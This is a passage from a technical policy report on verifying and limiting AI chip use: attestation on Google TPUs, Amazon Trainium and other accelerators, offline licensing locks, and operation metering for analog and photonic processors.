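Private AI Compute protects a service that Google runs. Until recently, customers who rented TPUs for their own models had nothing similar. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) described Google Cloud's confidential computing products in June, and the accelerators it named were Nvidia GPUs. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a comparable service for Apple devices, also uses Nvidia GPUs when it runs on Google Cloud, along with Intel enclaves and Google's Titan chip.

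On November 9 Google announced the TPU 8tx, which AMD describes as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). It uses the same accelerator chip as the ordinary TPU 8t, but its host is an AMD processor. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD's enclave technology checks each TPU's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. Data stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU, and hardware isolation protects them while the TPU processes them.

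This closely resembles the exchange that SPDM and TDISP standardise, and it is the best public evidence that a TPU can identify itself to another company's processor. It is unclear whether the TPU's key is on the die or in a chip beside it, and TechRadar reports that important security details remain unpublished. According to TechRadar, Google chose AMD because Google's audited confidential computing system works only on x86 processors, the type AMD and Intel make, while its own Axion processor uses Arm's design. If that is right, Google's most secure TPU product depends on a competitor's signing keys as well as its own.

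### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's security is mostly in the server around the accelerator. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes three parts. Nitro cards are circuit boards, physically separate from the main processor, that handle networking, storage and other input and output. The Nitro hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers, has no remote login. The Nitro security chip is the root of trust and protects the firmware from unauthorised changes.

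The isolation is always on. Two Amazon employees said in a talk, transcribed by machine in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that customers get it at no extra cost and without changing their code. NCC Group reviewed the system in 2023 and affirmed Amazon's claims. In 2026 Amazon added the Nitro Isolation Engine, which comes with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that one customer's virtual machine cannot leak data to another. This is unusually strong evidence about the software that separates customers, but it does not show what a Trainium chip computes.

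Amazon introduced attestation in stages. Nitro Enclaves, released in 2020, could prove what code they ran but had only processors and memory. In 2022 Amazon released NitroTPM, its version of a trusted platform module, a standard component that records measurements of the software a machine loads. In 2025 EC2 Instance Attestation extended attestation to whole rented machines, including those with AI accelerators.

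The customer builds a machine image, a complete copy of the software the machine will run, and receives reference measurements for it. Once running, the machine can request a document, signed by Amazon, that contains its actual measurements. A key service compares the two sets of measurements and releases the keys to the customer's data or model only if they match. Customers can use Amazon's key service or build the check into their own.

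A developer renting Trainium chips could therefore give a regulator a signed document about the software that trained its model, and the regulator could check it without access to Amazon's internal systems. Amazon is ahead of Private AI Compute in this respect. But the signature comes from Nitro and describes the rented machine. Neither Wilson's slides nor the talk mentions a signature by the Trainium chip, so the regulator would be trusting Amazon about which accelerator the machine contained.

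The document also covers only what the system measured. This is the first lesson in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), a review that found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, in a service built on AMD enclaves and Nvidia's confidential GPUs. On a Trainium machine, a training script downloaded after start-up could go unmeasured, so a regulator would have to require an image that runs only approved programs.

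### Other accelerators

AMD's Instinct chips are GPUs, and their security features resemble Nvidia's. An on-chip security processor checks firmware signatures, and AMD advertises integrity checks and encrypted traffic between GPUs for its MI350 series. Microsoft's approach with its Maia accelerator is probably closer to Google's. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026), an article on roots of trust in AI hardware, discusses Microsoft's Cerberus alongside Nvidia's Hopper and Google's Titan. Cerberus is a separate security chip that checks the firmware on a server's boards. Microsoft has also said that Maia's network can encrypt its traffic. Microsoft runs Maia in its own data centres, so the operator and the manufacturer are again the same company.

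Intel's open-source Linux driver for Gaudi cards can request a signed report on how a card started up, which would be useful to a regulator. The host supplies a random number, and the card returns its measurements, a signature and a certificate. The driver function does not prove that every card sold has a working key, but anyone who owns a Gaudi card could test whether theirs does.

Ascend-CC, a design that Huawei's researchers published in 2024, protects models and data on the company's Ascend accelerator without an enclave on the host. Nvidia's H100 needs that enclave, so in this respect Ascend-CC depends less on the host. But it is a research design and does not show how the Ascend chips on sale behave. An American regulator would also have little reason to trust a signature that Huawei vouches for.

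Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, with 900,000 cores, and Groq designed chips for running trained models quickly. Both have offered much of their computing as an online service, where the customer never handles the device and has no reason to request a signature from it. A single root of trust on a wafer-scale chip could attest to as much computing as dozens of GPUs provide, which would leave fewer devices to inspect but make each stolen key more valuable to a cheater.

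### When TPUs and Trainium leave their makers' buildings

Most TPUs and Trainium chips still run in data centres that Google or Amazon operates. The operator bought, installed and counted them, so it can vouch for them from its own records. This is changing, faster for TPUs than for Trainium. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reported the start of sales in July, and Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 TPU customers, though most of them may only rent. Select customers will also be able to install the 8tx in their own buildings.

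Amazon is about a year behind. It plans to sell Trainium directly from late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). The Chip Security Act's basic mechanisms could become compulsory at about the same time.

Selling the chips removes the physical security of Google's data centres, which Google counts among Private AI Compute's defences, and lets an outside buyer open the server and probe the wiring. Google Cloud's design principles partly address this risk, since they treat everything outside the chip package, including cables and circuit boards, as untrusted. Borg Prime is harder to replace, because a TPU in someone else's building needs a certificate that an outsider can check without Google's internal network.

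For a regulator, though, a sale also has an advantage. When Google runs its own TPUs, it makes the declaration and also signs the evidence for it. If Meta runs them, the signature comes from a different company than the declaration, as it does when Nvidia signs for the buyer of an H100. Google isn't neutral, because it wants to keep its customers, but it has much less reason to hide a customer's training run than its own.

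How Amazon sells Trainium also affects whether its existing attestation is available to buyers. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to sell an integrated package and will not sell separate accelerators. If the package includes the Nitro cards and security chip, the attestation could come with it. A Trainium chip sold alone would have neither that hardware nor the attestation.

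The new buyers also bring TPUs more fully under export rules. The 8tx has the 8t's reported speed of 12.6 petaflops at 4 bits, so its TPP is 12,600 × 4, or 50,400, more than ten times the 4,800 threshold. An 8tx shipped to a customer abroad would therefore be a 3A090.a chip.

### A test for any product

Four questions, drawn from the cases above, are enough to judge whether a product's attestation would be useful to someone outside the company.

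An attestation is no more trustworthy than whoever controls and certifies the signing key. If that is the operator, it can sign false attestations.

If only the manufacturer's servers can check an attestation signature, outsiders have to trust the manufacturer. For some of its other enclaves, Google already lets customers have the evidence checked by Intel's verification service instead of by Google. Nothing in principle prevents the same arrangement for TPUs.

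An inventory of this hardware needs to record whether each accelerator die has its own identity. Without one, an owner might move accelerators to another server while the original host kept producing valid signatures, which would defeat location checks in particular.

Is attestation on by default? If the owner has to enable it, a regulator will receive evidence only from owners who choose to cooperate.

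| Product | Signing key | Who can verify | Identity on the die | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | in each GPU, certified by Nvidia | anyone with Nvidia's certificates | yes | no, the operator enables it |
| TPUs in Private AI Compute | in the server's Titan chip, under Google's control | Google, and auditors it admits | not described | yes, within the service |
| TPU 8tx | AMD's for the host, unpublished for the TPU | unpublished | likely but unconfirmed | unpublished |
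| Trainium on Amazon's cloud | Amazon's Nitro system | anyone with Amazon's certificate | not described | no, although isolation is |

The H100 is strongest on die identity, the hardest property to add after manufacture. Google and Amazon could change who verifies and what is on by default with software and a decision to publish. If a TPU or Trainium die has no key of its own, a software update cannot give it one as secure as a key fused in at the factory. For chips already installed, the nearest substitute would be a security chip on the same board.

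## Placing attestation and licensing in an analog or photonic system

Unlike the H100, whose firmware Nvidia signs, an analog core has no firmware to sign. It has physical settings, such as the conductance of a memory cell or the voltage on a small heater that delays a beam of light, and these cannot be signed. Any mechanism that attests to an analog accelerator, or stops it from running without a license, therefore has to sit in the equipment around the core.

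Attestation and licensing could be placed in the host processor, the digital controller, the data converters, or the package that holds the core. Governance proposals have focused on digital chips, so the comparison of these four locations is mostly inferred from how the hardware works, with some help from research on protecting analog circuits from piracy.

### Four places for a lock

The host processor handles the program, the weights and the inputs before the accelerator does. Software in an enclave on the host could attest to all three and block any job without a permit. But an owner could bypass these checks by moving the accelerators to another server, because makers design photonic accelerators to fit ordinary servers. The research processor in Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* comes on a standard card, and a server holds up to eight of them with two Intel Xeon processors as hosts.

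The digital controller schedules every operation, loads every block of weights and applies the calibration, so it can measure more than any other part. It can also stop the cores completely by not driving them. The maker's design determines how hard the controller is to replace. In the system of Zhu and colleagues, it is a field-programmable gate array connected to separate converters. An owner could load different firmware onto it unless the maker had chosen a model that accepts only signed firmware.

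Lightmatter's processor is much harder to separate from its controller. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), a survey of the field, lists four photonic cores and two 12-nanometre control chips stacked vertically in one package. Dedicated circuits constantly stabilise each of about a million photonic components. An owner who wanted a different controller would have to design one that could also stabilise these components, then fit it to each package without damaging the cores.

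The data converters handle every number that enters or leaves a core. A circuit there could record or interrupt this traffic, but it could not identify which model the numbers belonged to. Converters can also be locked without extra circuitry. *Locking by Untuning* proposes using a circuit's tuning settings as its secret key, and demonstrates this on an analog-to-digital converter with 194 bits of settings. With the wrong settings, the converter no longer meets its specification.

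A lock that adds noise when the key is wrong can ruin a radio receiver, but it may not ruin an AI accelerator. In *Anti-Piracy of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits in FD-SOI*, Tlili, Sayed and colleagues simulated such a lock with a 168-bit key on a converter circuit for radio signals. With the right key, the signal was about 40,000 times as strong as the noise. In their improved version, the best of the wrong keys they tried still left it about 700 times as strong. The photonic core of Zhu and colleagues computes with a ratio of only 50 to 60. The comparison is rough because the circuits differ, but a lock that works by adding noise is poorly suited to hardware whose users already accept so much of it.

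A manufacturer could also supply a whole core's calibration only to licensed owners. Tlili and colleagues warn that locks of this kind fail if an attacker can work out the calibration independently, and this is now possible for small photonic chips. In *Local Variance-Based Calibration of Programmable Photonic Interferometer Meshes*, Elmas, Litvin and Nötzel (2026) automatically calibrated a chip with eight inputs and eight outputs, starting from random settings and measuring only the brightness of the outputs. In a test computation, their calibration gave more uniform and stable outputs than the manufacturer's own. They expect the number of measurement rounds to grow only in proportion to the width of the chip. Nobody has shown this on a processor with a million components, but withholding the calibration seems more likely to delay unlicensed use than to prevent it.

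The package can at least identify the core inside it. Tiny manufacturing flaws make each photonic chip respond slightly differently to the same settings, and a device that uses these flaws as a fingerprint is called a physically unclonable function. *Photonic processors that carry their own unclonable fingerprint* (Arnal Martínez, Martínez-Carrasco Romero and colleagues, 2026) reports that two processors of the same design, given the same challenges, produced answers that differed in 44% of their bits. After the researchers adjusted one chip to cancel its measured phase differences from the other, 29% of the bits still differed. Repeated answers from a single chip differed in only about 3% of their bits.

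A fingerprint does not show what the core is computing, and it cannot by itself stop anyone from using the core. *Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project* (Pavanello, Marchand and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's plan to combine the fingerprints of a photonic chip and its control chip into one response, so that a remote verifier could detect if either chip were replaced. However, the core would still work with any controller able to drive it.

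| Place | What it can measure | What it can stop | What the owner must replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor | programs, weights and inputs sent to the card | jobs sent through that host | the server |
| Digital controller | all of these, plus calibration and every command to the cores | the cores | firmware, a separate chip or a stacked chip, depending on the design |
| Data converters | numbers entering and leaving the cores | the signals | separate converters, or the controller chip if they are built into it |
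| Core's package | which core is present | nothing by itself | the core |

### What it costs to remove a lock

A lock protects a chip only if removing it costs about as much as rebuilding the part that makes the chip useful. An attacker can get around a lock on the host for the price of another server, and a lock in a separate controller for the cost of designing another controller.

The cost of bypassing a lock also depends on whether the owner pays it once or for every chip. A replacement controller is expensive to design, but the same design works for ten thousand cards, and mature-node foundries could probably make it. Removing a control chip from a stack is slow, and the owner would have to do it for each package, at some risk to the core. The best place for a lock in a photonic accelerator is therefore a controller that is stacked with the cores and contains the circuits that keep them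 stable. Makers are already moving in this direction for speed. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also joins photonic and electronic chips in one package.

### What an attestation should cover

For a digital chip, a fingerprint of the firmware and settings covers most of what a verifier needs to know. For an analog accelerator, the attestation needs to cover the controller's firmware, the calibration tables and the weights. The firmware is the easiest of these to attest, because a root of trust in the controller can measure it at start-up, as Caliptra does in digital chips.

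The calibration table translates each weight into a voltage or another physical setting, so it is part of the computation. If an owner could change the table freely, the controller could correctly attest to the declared weights while the core multiplied by different ones. The risk is greatest in a crossbar with a separate correction for every cell, because such a table could contain a whole second model. The risk is smaller in a photonic core that reuses one table for thousands of blocks of weights.

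Calibration changes during use, so a verifier cannot compare the calibration table with a fixed reference value. *Toward Lifelong-Sustainable Electronic-Photonic AI Systems via Extreme Efficiency, Reconfigurability, and Robustness* (2025) describes a method called DOCTOR that corrects photonic chips for temperature drift while they work, using 0.1% to 5% of their cycles. The chip could instead attest to the calibration program, which does not change, and have its controller sign each new table and reject any that differs too much from the last. This is an inference from the hardware and would need testing on a real chip.

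The attestation should cover the weights in digital form, before the controller converts them. In *Reconfigurable Integrated Photonic Chips as Dual-Purpose Neuromorphic Accelerators and Physical Unclonable Functions*, Sarantoglou, Da Ros and colleagues (2025) trained a system with a photonic front end to clean up a signal sent through 25 kilometres of fibre. The digital weights it learned depended so strongly on the chip's imperfections that they could identify the chip. Two chips doing the same job may therefore have different weights, and a regulator could not expect the fingerprints of those weights to match. In a crossbar, the controller would have to record the fingerprint when it loads the weights and log every later write, because reading the cells back gives only approximate values.

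Pavanello and colleagues designed a way to attest the memory of a photonic accelerator. The verifier sends a challenge and the time, and the chip's physical fingerprint turns them into a random order for reading the memory. The device hashes each piece of memory together with a fresh fingerprint response and the previous hash, and must finish within a time limit. This keeps the device from hiding altered code by moving it around during the check. The verifier needs a correct copy of the memory and a model of the fingerprint. The copy is hard to keep current because the calibration tables change, and anyone who stole the model could imitate the chip.

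### Offline licensing, step by step

The most detailed design for a lock built into the silicon comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown location with no internet connection, so the chip has to stop by default and keep running only with fresh permission:

1. The lock generates a random 128-bit number, the challenge, and the chip's owner passes it to the authority that issues licences.
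2. If the authority approves, it signs a permit for that number with its private key.
3. The lock checks the signature against the authority's public key, which is part of its wiring, and checks that the permit answers the current challenge.
4. If both checks succeed, the lock adds a set amount to its allowance. The allowance is zero whenever the chip is switched on.
5. The lock subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it lets through.
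6. At zero, the permit has expired, and the lock halts the logic it controls until a new permit arrives.

The random challenge prevents an owner from using one permit twice. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design for existing chips in which each permit has a serial number instead, and the chip stores the highest one it has used. This requires memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. The challenge avoids this problem, but about 10 kilobytes must leave the data centre at each renewal, which operators of isolated sites may dislike.

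The 2024 design measures use in clock cycles. Its example permit allows one chip 10^15 cycles, which a photonic accelerator running at 1 GHz would use up in about eleven and a half days. Clock cycles suit analog hardware because every controller has a clock, whatever physics the core uses. A cycle limit restricts how long a chip runs but not how much it computes, since a larger core does more in each cycle, but counting the operations themselves is harder.

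### Thousands of small locks

Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of independent "security blocks" across the chip, each with its own challenge, signature check and allowance. Each block also does a small but necessary job, such as steering data packets left or right, and stops doing it when its allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks, rather than a single lock, without damaging the logic beside them.

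The blocks use a small share of a large GPU's transistors. The signature circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie estimates that the whole block needs fewer than 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would take at most 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

If a photonic accelerator's controller has one billion transistors, the same 10,000 blocks would take up 40% of it. Using 1% of the controller, or 10 million transistors, would allow 250 blocks. The hypothetical five-core chip has 2,560 input and output channels, so each block would have to guard about ten. One block per channel would take up about a tenth of the controller. Blocks with room for the physical defences Ansari has in mind would be larger, and if they were twice the size, only 125 would fit in that 1%.

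This is the hard case. The chips in Lightmatter's package have 50 billion transistors between them, so 10,000 blocks would take 0.8%.

Even 250 blocks per chip would be a serious obstacle to anyone who had to disable them one by one. An attack on 10,000 chips, Petrie's threshold for a large-scale attack, would involve 2.5 million blocks. But two of the design's other defences are weaker on a photonic accelerator. Petrie expects the finest features of chips below 7 nanometres to be too small for most ion-beam tools to edit, whereas Lightmatter's control chips are made at 12 nanometres. Petrie also assumes that a fault anywhere spoils the whole computation. An analog accelerator can often work around a bad channel, and DOCTOR's method already moves sensitive work to more stable cores. The blocks should therefore control functions that all the channels share, such as the order of operations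 or the addresses in memory.

### Weaknesses and what they cost

The most dangerous weaknesses let an attacker who succeeds once unlock every chip. They include a flaw in the permit-checking firmware, theft of the authority's signing key, and a backdoor added during design or manufacturing. To look for backdoors, Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

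Physical attacks mostly have to be repeated on each chip. Disturbing the power supply during a check is cheap but unreliable, and it must succeed many more times on a chip with hundreds of blocks. The blocks in Petrie's main design contain only a public key, so there is no secret key to extract from them, but key extraction remains a threat to attestation, which needs a private key.

Göhring de Magalhães, Nicolescu and Nikdast (2023), in *Integrated Photonic AI Accelerators under Hardware Security Attacks*, argue that the interfaces between the photonic and electronic parts of an accelerator create vulnerabilities that security methods for purely electronic systems cannot fully address. An attacker can reach these interfaces much more easily when the two parts are on separate boards than when they are stacked in one package.

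### Would the GPU mechanisms simply be bypassed?

Most designs for hardware-enabled mechanisms could technically be used in accelerators other than Nvidia's GPUs, although the existing features are tied to those GPUs. This partly answers the common objection that buyers can avoid the mechanisms by choosing other hardware. Whether buyers would switch is an economic question.

Nvidia's signed firmware, performance counters and enclave mode work only on Nvidia chips. A firmware update could add Petrie's 2024 licensing design to H100s because those chips appear to have the three features it needs: firmware verification, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and memory that an attacker cannot easily change. A photonic card that lacks these features could not gain them through an update.

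If a GPU hands part of a model to a photonic card, a licence on the GPU that counts arithmetic will not count that part, while one that counts clock cycles will keep running down as the GPU waits. Either licence would still stop the whole system when it expired if the photonic card could not work without the GPU. Q.ANT's demonstration paired its photonic processor with an AMD GPU, so a lock in Nvidia's firmware would not have affected it.

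The licensing protocol is not specific to Nvidia. It needs a source of random numbers, a public key, a signature check and a counter, all of which standard digital circuits can provide. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that permits could cover a number of memory transfers instead of operations. Analog accelerators also make memory transfers, since their inputs come from digital memory. Attestation needs a private key and measured firmware, which any digital root of trust can supply.

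The installed base does not carry over, so each maker would have to build the parts into its own controller. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a more secure hardware version would take two to four years. Q.ANT's commercial systems are due in the second half of 2027, so a hardware lock that nobody has started designing would probably not be ready in time. For those systems, the realistic options are firmware, if the controller can verify it, or an external enclosure.

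### The case against licensing

Licensing creates a single point of failure. Petrie builds the public key into the wiring so that nobody can change it. If the authority lost every copy of the matching private key, the chips would therefore stop permanently. A network failure could stop them temporarily. Petrie's remedies are encrypted backups of the key in several places, a different key for each batch of chips, and permits that last for days, so that operators have time to send challenges by satellite or carry them on a storage device. These are sensible measures against accidents, but they do less about a design flaw in the blocks themselves, which could stop legitimate work on every chip of that design.

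The more difficult objection is that offline licensing could be abused. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents it as a "pause button" that would let governments or international bodies halt AI development after the chips are in use, but a government could also use it against a rival country or a domestic critic. Ansari expects chip-importing states to resist, and points out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot remotely shut down a country's nuclear facilities.

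The usual reply is to divide the power. Petrie suggests that several regulators should have to sign each permit, perhaps two thirds of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards conflict in a system that stops by default, because requiring more signatures makes permits harder to forge but easier to block. Suppose that nine governments hold keys and a permit needs six signatures. A thief would have to steal six keys to forge a permit, but any four governments could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If a permit needed only three signatures, a shutdown would take seven refusals, but three stolen keys would be enough for forgery. With five signatures, forgery would take five stolen keys and a shutdown would take five refusals, so both risks would remain.

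*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) goes further and proposes that the people affected by an AI agent decide, through weighted contributions, whether it receives its next signed compute licence. The scheme is for agents with a definable community of stakeholders and reversible effects. It excludes catastrophic harms, which are the main reason for wanting an off-switch on powerful chips.

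Chip makers could also abuse the power by favouring some customers or charging for renewals. Petrie's 2024 design leaves licensing decisions to a regulator because makers have a conflict of interest, although makers could distribute the permits. Analog and photonic chip makers are also often young companies that could go out of business. If such a maker alone held the signing key, its customers' hardware would stop working soon after it closed.

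Attestation avoids most of these problems because a missing signature does not stop a machine. It is also more proportionate than licensing while analog and photonic chips remain co-processors that nobody uses to train large models. A maker could include a key, signed firmware and a protected counter now and leave out the permit check. Buyers would have reason to ask who could add the check later, since a firmware update might be enough on such a chip.

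## Metering the use of analog and photonic cores

A protected counter helps a regulator only if it counts something related to AI training. Most rules measure training in arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers report that figure themselves, and Ansari points out that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check it. A meter on the chip could provide that check, and a licence that expires after a set amount of computation requires such a meter.

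Digital chips can count operations as their logic performs them. An analog core multiplies continuously and has no discrete operations to count, so its meter has to count something else.

### Metering on digital chips

The performance counters already on digital chips would be the cheapest meter, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that the user can control and reset them.

Even coarse readings are informative if nobody tampers with them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They also tried 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference (running a finished model) or padding it with idle time. The classifier caught five of them less than 90%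 of the time. The results assume that some mechanism stops an operator who owns the hardware from altering the readings.

A purpose-built counter, which O'Gara and colleagues call a secure meter, would be inaccessible to the user and would reset only on permitted occasions, such as a licence renewal. Its count would also have to survive a power cut. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip cannot save every operation there. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour, with a capacitor to power one last save when the supply fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power just before each save and keep nearly an hour of work off the count. The main weakness of secure meters is that nobody has built one for an AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, once developed, would take four years to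 become widespread.

A separate guarantee processor could instead watch the accelerator's traffic. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how such processors could total the work of a whole cluster. Each processor keeps a log of the work done by every accelerator that has contributed to its data, and attaches the log to any data it sends. The receiving processor merges it with its own log, keeping the higher figure for each accelerator so that no work counts twice. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would count A's 2,000 twice and reach 5,000. The log records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes.

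The weakness of this design is that the guarantee processor cannot use traffic to count the operations inside the accelerator. It has to get each chip's total from performance counters, the code sent to the chip, or an estimate based on power use.

Power is a poor basis for that estimate. Baker and colleagues suggest multiplying an AI chip's power draw by its energy efficiency. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used data from Nvidia A100 GPUs to calculate how much work a cheating operator could hide from such a measurement. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit multiplications of zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit numbers chosen for their high energy use. The A100 also does 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit rate. An operator who declared 16-bit work for 42% of the chip's capacity could, in the worst case, fill the remaining time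 with 8-bit work. The power reading then could not rule out hidden operations equal to 116% of the chip's full 16-bit capacity. Under the strictest extra conditions they considered, which included repeating the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%.

A power reading would probably be even less informative for a photonic core. Multiplying with light takes almost no energy, and most of the energy goes to the converters, lasers and control circuits around the core. The reading would therefore depend much more on how many numbers entered the core than on how many multiplications each number was used in.

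### Counting at the converters

Data converters are the natural place to count, because in today's designs nearly every input has to pass through one. In a core that holds its weights in place, each input then meets one weight for every output. In the hypothetical chip's 256 × 256 cores, a single input sample triggers 256 multiply-accumulates, and a vector of 256 samples triggers 65,536. If S is the number of input samples and N the number of outputs that each sample reaches, then

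operations ≤ 2 × N × S

*A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) rates an N × N photonic core that takes in f vectors a second at 2 × N² × f operations a second. The factor of 2 is the same as in the TPP formula.

The example chip has five such cores running at 1 GHz, so it does about 6.6 × 10^14 operations a second. Ten thousand of these chips at full use would do 6.6 × 10^18 operations a second. They would reach the EU's 10^25 threshold in about 18 days and 10^26, the reporting threshold in the US executive order in force until January 2025, in about six months. By day 18, the meter on each core would have counted about 1.5 × 10^15 input vectors.

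The meter could be very simple. The controller sends a whole vector to a core at once, so one counter of a few thousand transistors per core would be enough. It should sit in the digital register that feeds the converters, because some designs have no conventional converter to attach it to but still have the register. For example, *The Unlikely Hero* (2024) describes optical DACs, in which the bits directly switch segments of a light modulator. This meter is inferred from how the hardware works, and nobody has published a working version.

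The number of operations per sample depends on the design. The photonic processor of Zhu, Fardoost and colleagues has a mode that sends both the matrix and the vector through converters one element at a time. Each multiplication then uses a new sample from each, so there is 1 operation per sample instead of 256. A regulator would have to establish this ratio for every chip model before using sample counts to estimate operations.

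### Why designers try to avoid conversions

Converting signals between digital and analog form can take much of a core's energy and chip area. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) simulated three families of photonic processor in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* and found that DACs and light modulators used more energy than the lasers or data movement. In one photonic accelerator for language models, signal conversion takes more than half of the chip area, according to *Hybrid Photonic-digital Accelerator for Attention Mechanism* (2025). *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (2024) reports that ADCs are usually the largest overhead in electronic analog designs too.

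Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues collected typical figures from published devices. The usual measure is energy per conversion step, and an 8-bit converter has 2^8 (256) steps.

| Converter | Speed (samples per second) | Energy per step | Power at 8 bits | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 1 billion | 15 fJ | 3.8 mW | 0.04 mm² |
| ADC | 1 billion | 15 fJ | 3.8 mW | 0.06 mm² |
| DAC | 10 billion | 16 fJ | 41 mW | 0.05 mm² |
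| ADC | 10 billion | 50 fJ | 128 mW | 0.18 mm² |

The example chip needs 1,280 DACs and 1,280 ADCs, which on these figures would use about 10 watts and occupy 128 mm². The amplifiers in front of the ADCs would use another 38 watts. At ten times the speed, the converters alone would use about 216 watts. Other published figures differ considerably. *Green Light* (2026) lists a 4-bit DAC that uses 50 milliwatts and an ADC that takes a billion samples a second and occupies 0.002 mm², a thirtieth of the area in the table.

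Converters are a convenient place to count because every number has to pass through them, but the area and power they use give designers a strong reason to send fewer numbers through. *Toward Lifelong-Sustainable Electronic-Photonic AI Systems via Extreme Efficiency, Reconfigurability, and Robustness* reports that sharing input modulators and readout circuits in one photonic design saved 40% of the area and 22% of the power. Zhu, Ning and colleagues describe small analog memories that hold a modulator's voltage, so that one DAC can serve many devices in turn. The ratio of conversions to operations will therefore change from one product generation to the next, which makes metering at the converters awkward.

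### When the count and the work differ

The table below applies the basic counter, which credits each input vector with 65,536 multiply-accumulates, to several situations on the example chip.

| Situation | Recorded work ÷ actual or useful work |
|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, full blocks | 1 |
| 16-bit inputs, 8-bit weights | 2 |
| 16-bit inputs and weights | 4 |
| 300 × 300 matrix, padded with zeros | 2.9 |
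| one input vector shared by all five cores | 0.2 |
| one input vector held for ten cycles while the weights change | 0.1 |
| four cores in a row with no conversion between them | 0.25 |

Values above 1 mostly inconvenience the owner. The 300 × 300 matrix needs four blocks of 256 × 256, so the chip does 262,144 multiplications when 90,000 would be enough. Designs that encode numbers in the brightness of light may need up to four passes for one signed multiplication, because brightness can't be negative. Training software also repeats some work on purpose to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations that actually used 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator comparing a meter reading with a developer's declaration would have to allow for all of this, but the reading would still be a valid upper bound.

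If the converters keep running while the chip has no work, a counter driven by their clock will record full use. A counter that skips idle cycles is more accurate, but it relies on the signal that marks data as real, so that signal should come from the same protected controller as the counter.

Values below 1 would defeat the meter. Sharing is the easiest to correct, because the number of cores that one modulator feeds is fixed when the chip is made, and the regulator can include it in N. Held inputs need a second counter on the ADCs, because an input held for ten cycles passes through a DAC once but the ADCs read ten sets of results. A designer could also let the core add up several results before reading them, which lowers the ADC count but not the DAC count. Taking the larger of the two counts covers both cases. An owner who both held the inputs and delayed the readings would gain little,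 since the sum would equal a single multiplication by the combined weights.

The most serious difficulty is that a chip can skip conversions between layers. If light passes directly from one core to the next, only the first core has input converters. The meter can multiply its count by the number of cores if the chain is fixed, but not if the chip stores results as light and sends them through the same core again. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) recommends optical storage to reduce conversions. The only safe count would then be the core's peak speed multiplied by the time its laser is on. Long chains are unattractive for now, because each core adds its errors to those of the one before, and correcting them takes digital circuits. A rule written today could require a conversion, or at least a countable signal, between cores.

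The thresholds also fit analog cores badly. The EU counts floating-point operations, in which each number carries an exponent that sets its scale. The numbers that enter an analog core are usually plain integers, so on a literal reading the core's work might not count at all. The American order covered "integer or floating-point operations", which is a better model, but regulators would still have to decide whether an 8-bit operation should count as much as a 16-bit one. If 16 bits were the standard, weighting by bit length, as the TPP formula does, would increase the time the example cluster needs to reach 10^25 operations from 18 days to 35. The meter could keep a separate total for each input length, so the weights would not have to be fixed in hardware and the regulator could change them later.

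### Telling training from inference

A limit on training cannot rely on a total operation count alone, because a chip that runs a trained model for a year also performs many operations. The ratio of weight updates to input vectors might distinguish training from inference, since only training changes the weights.

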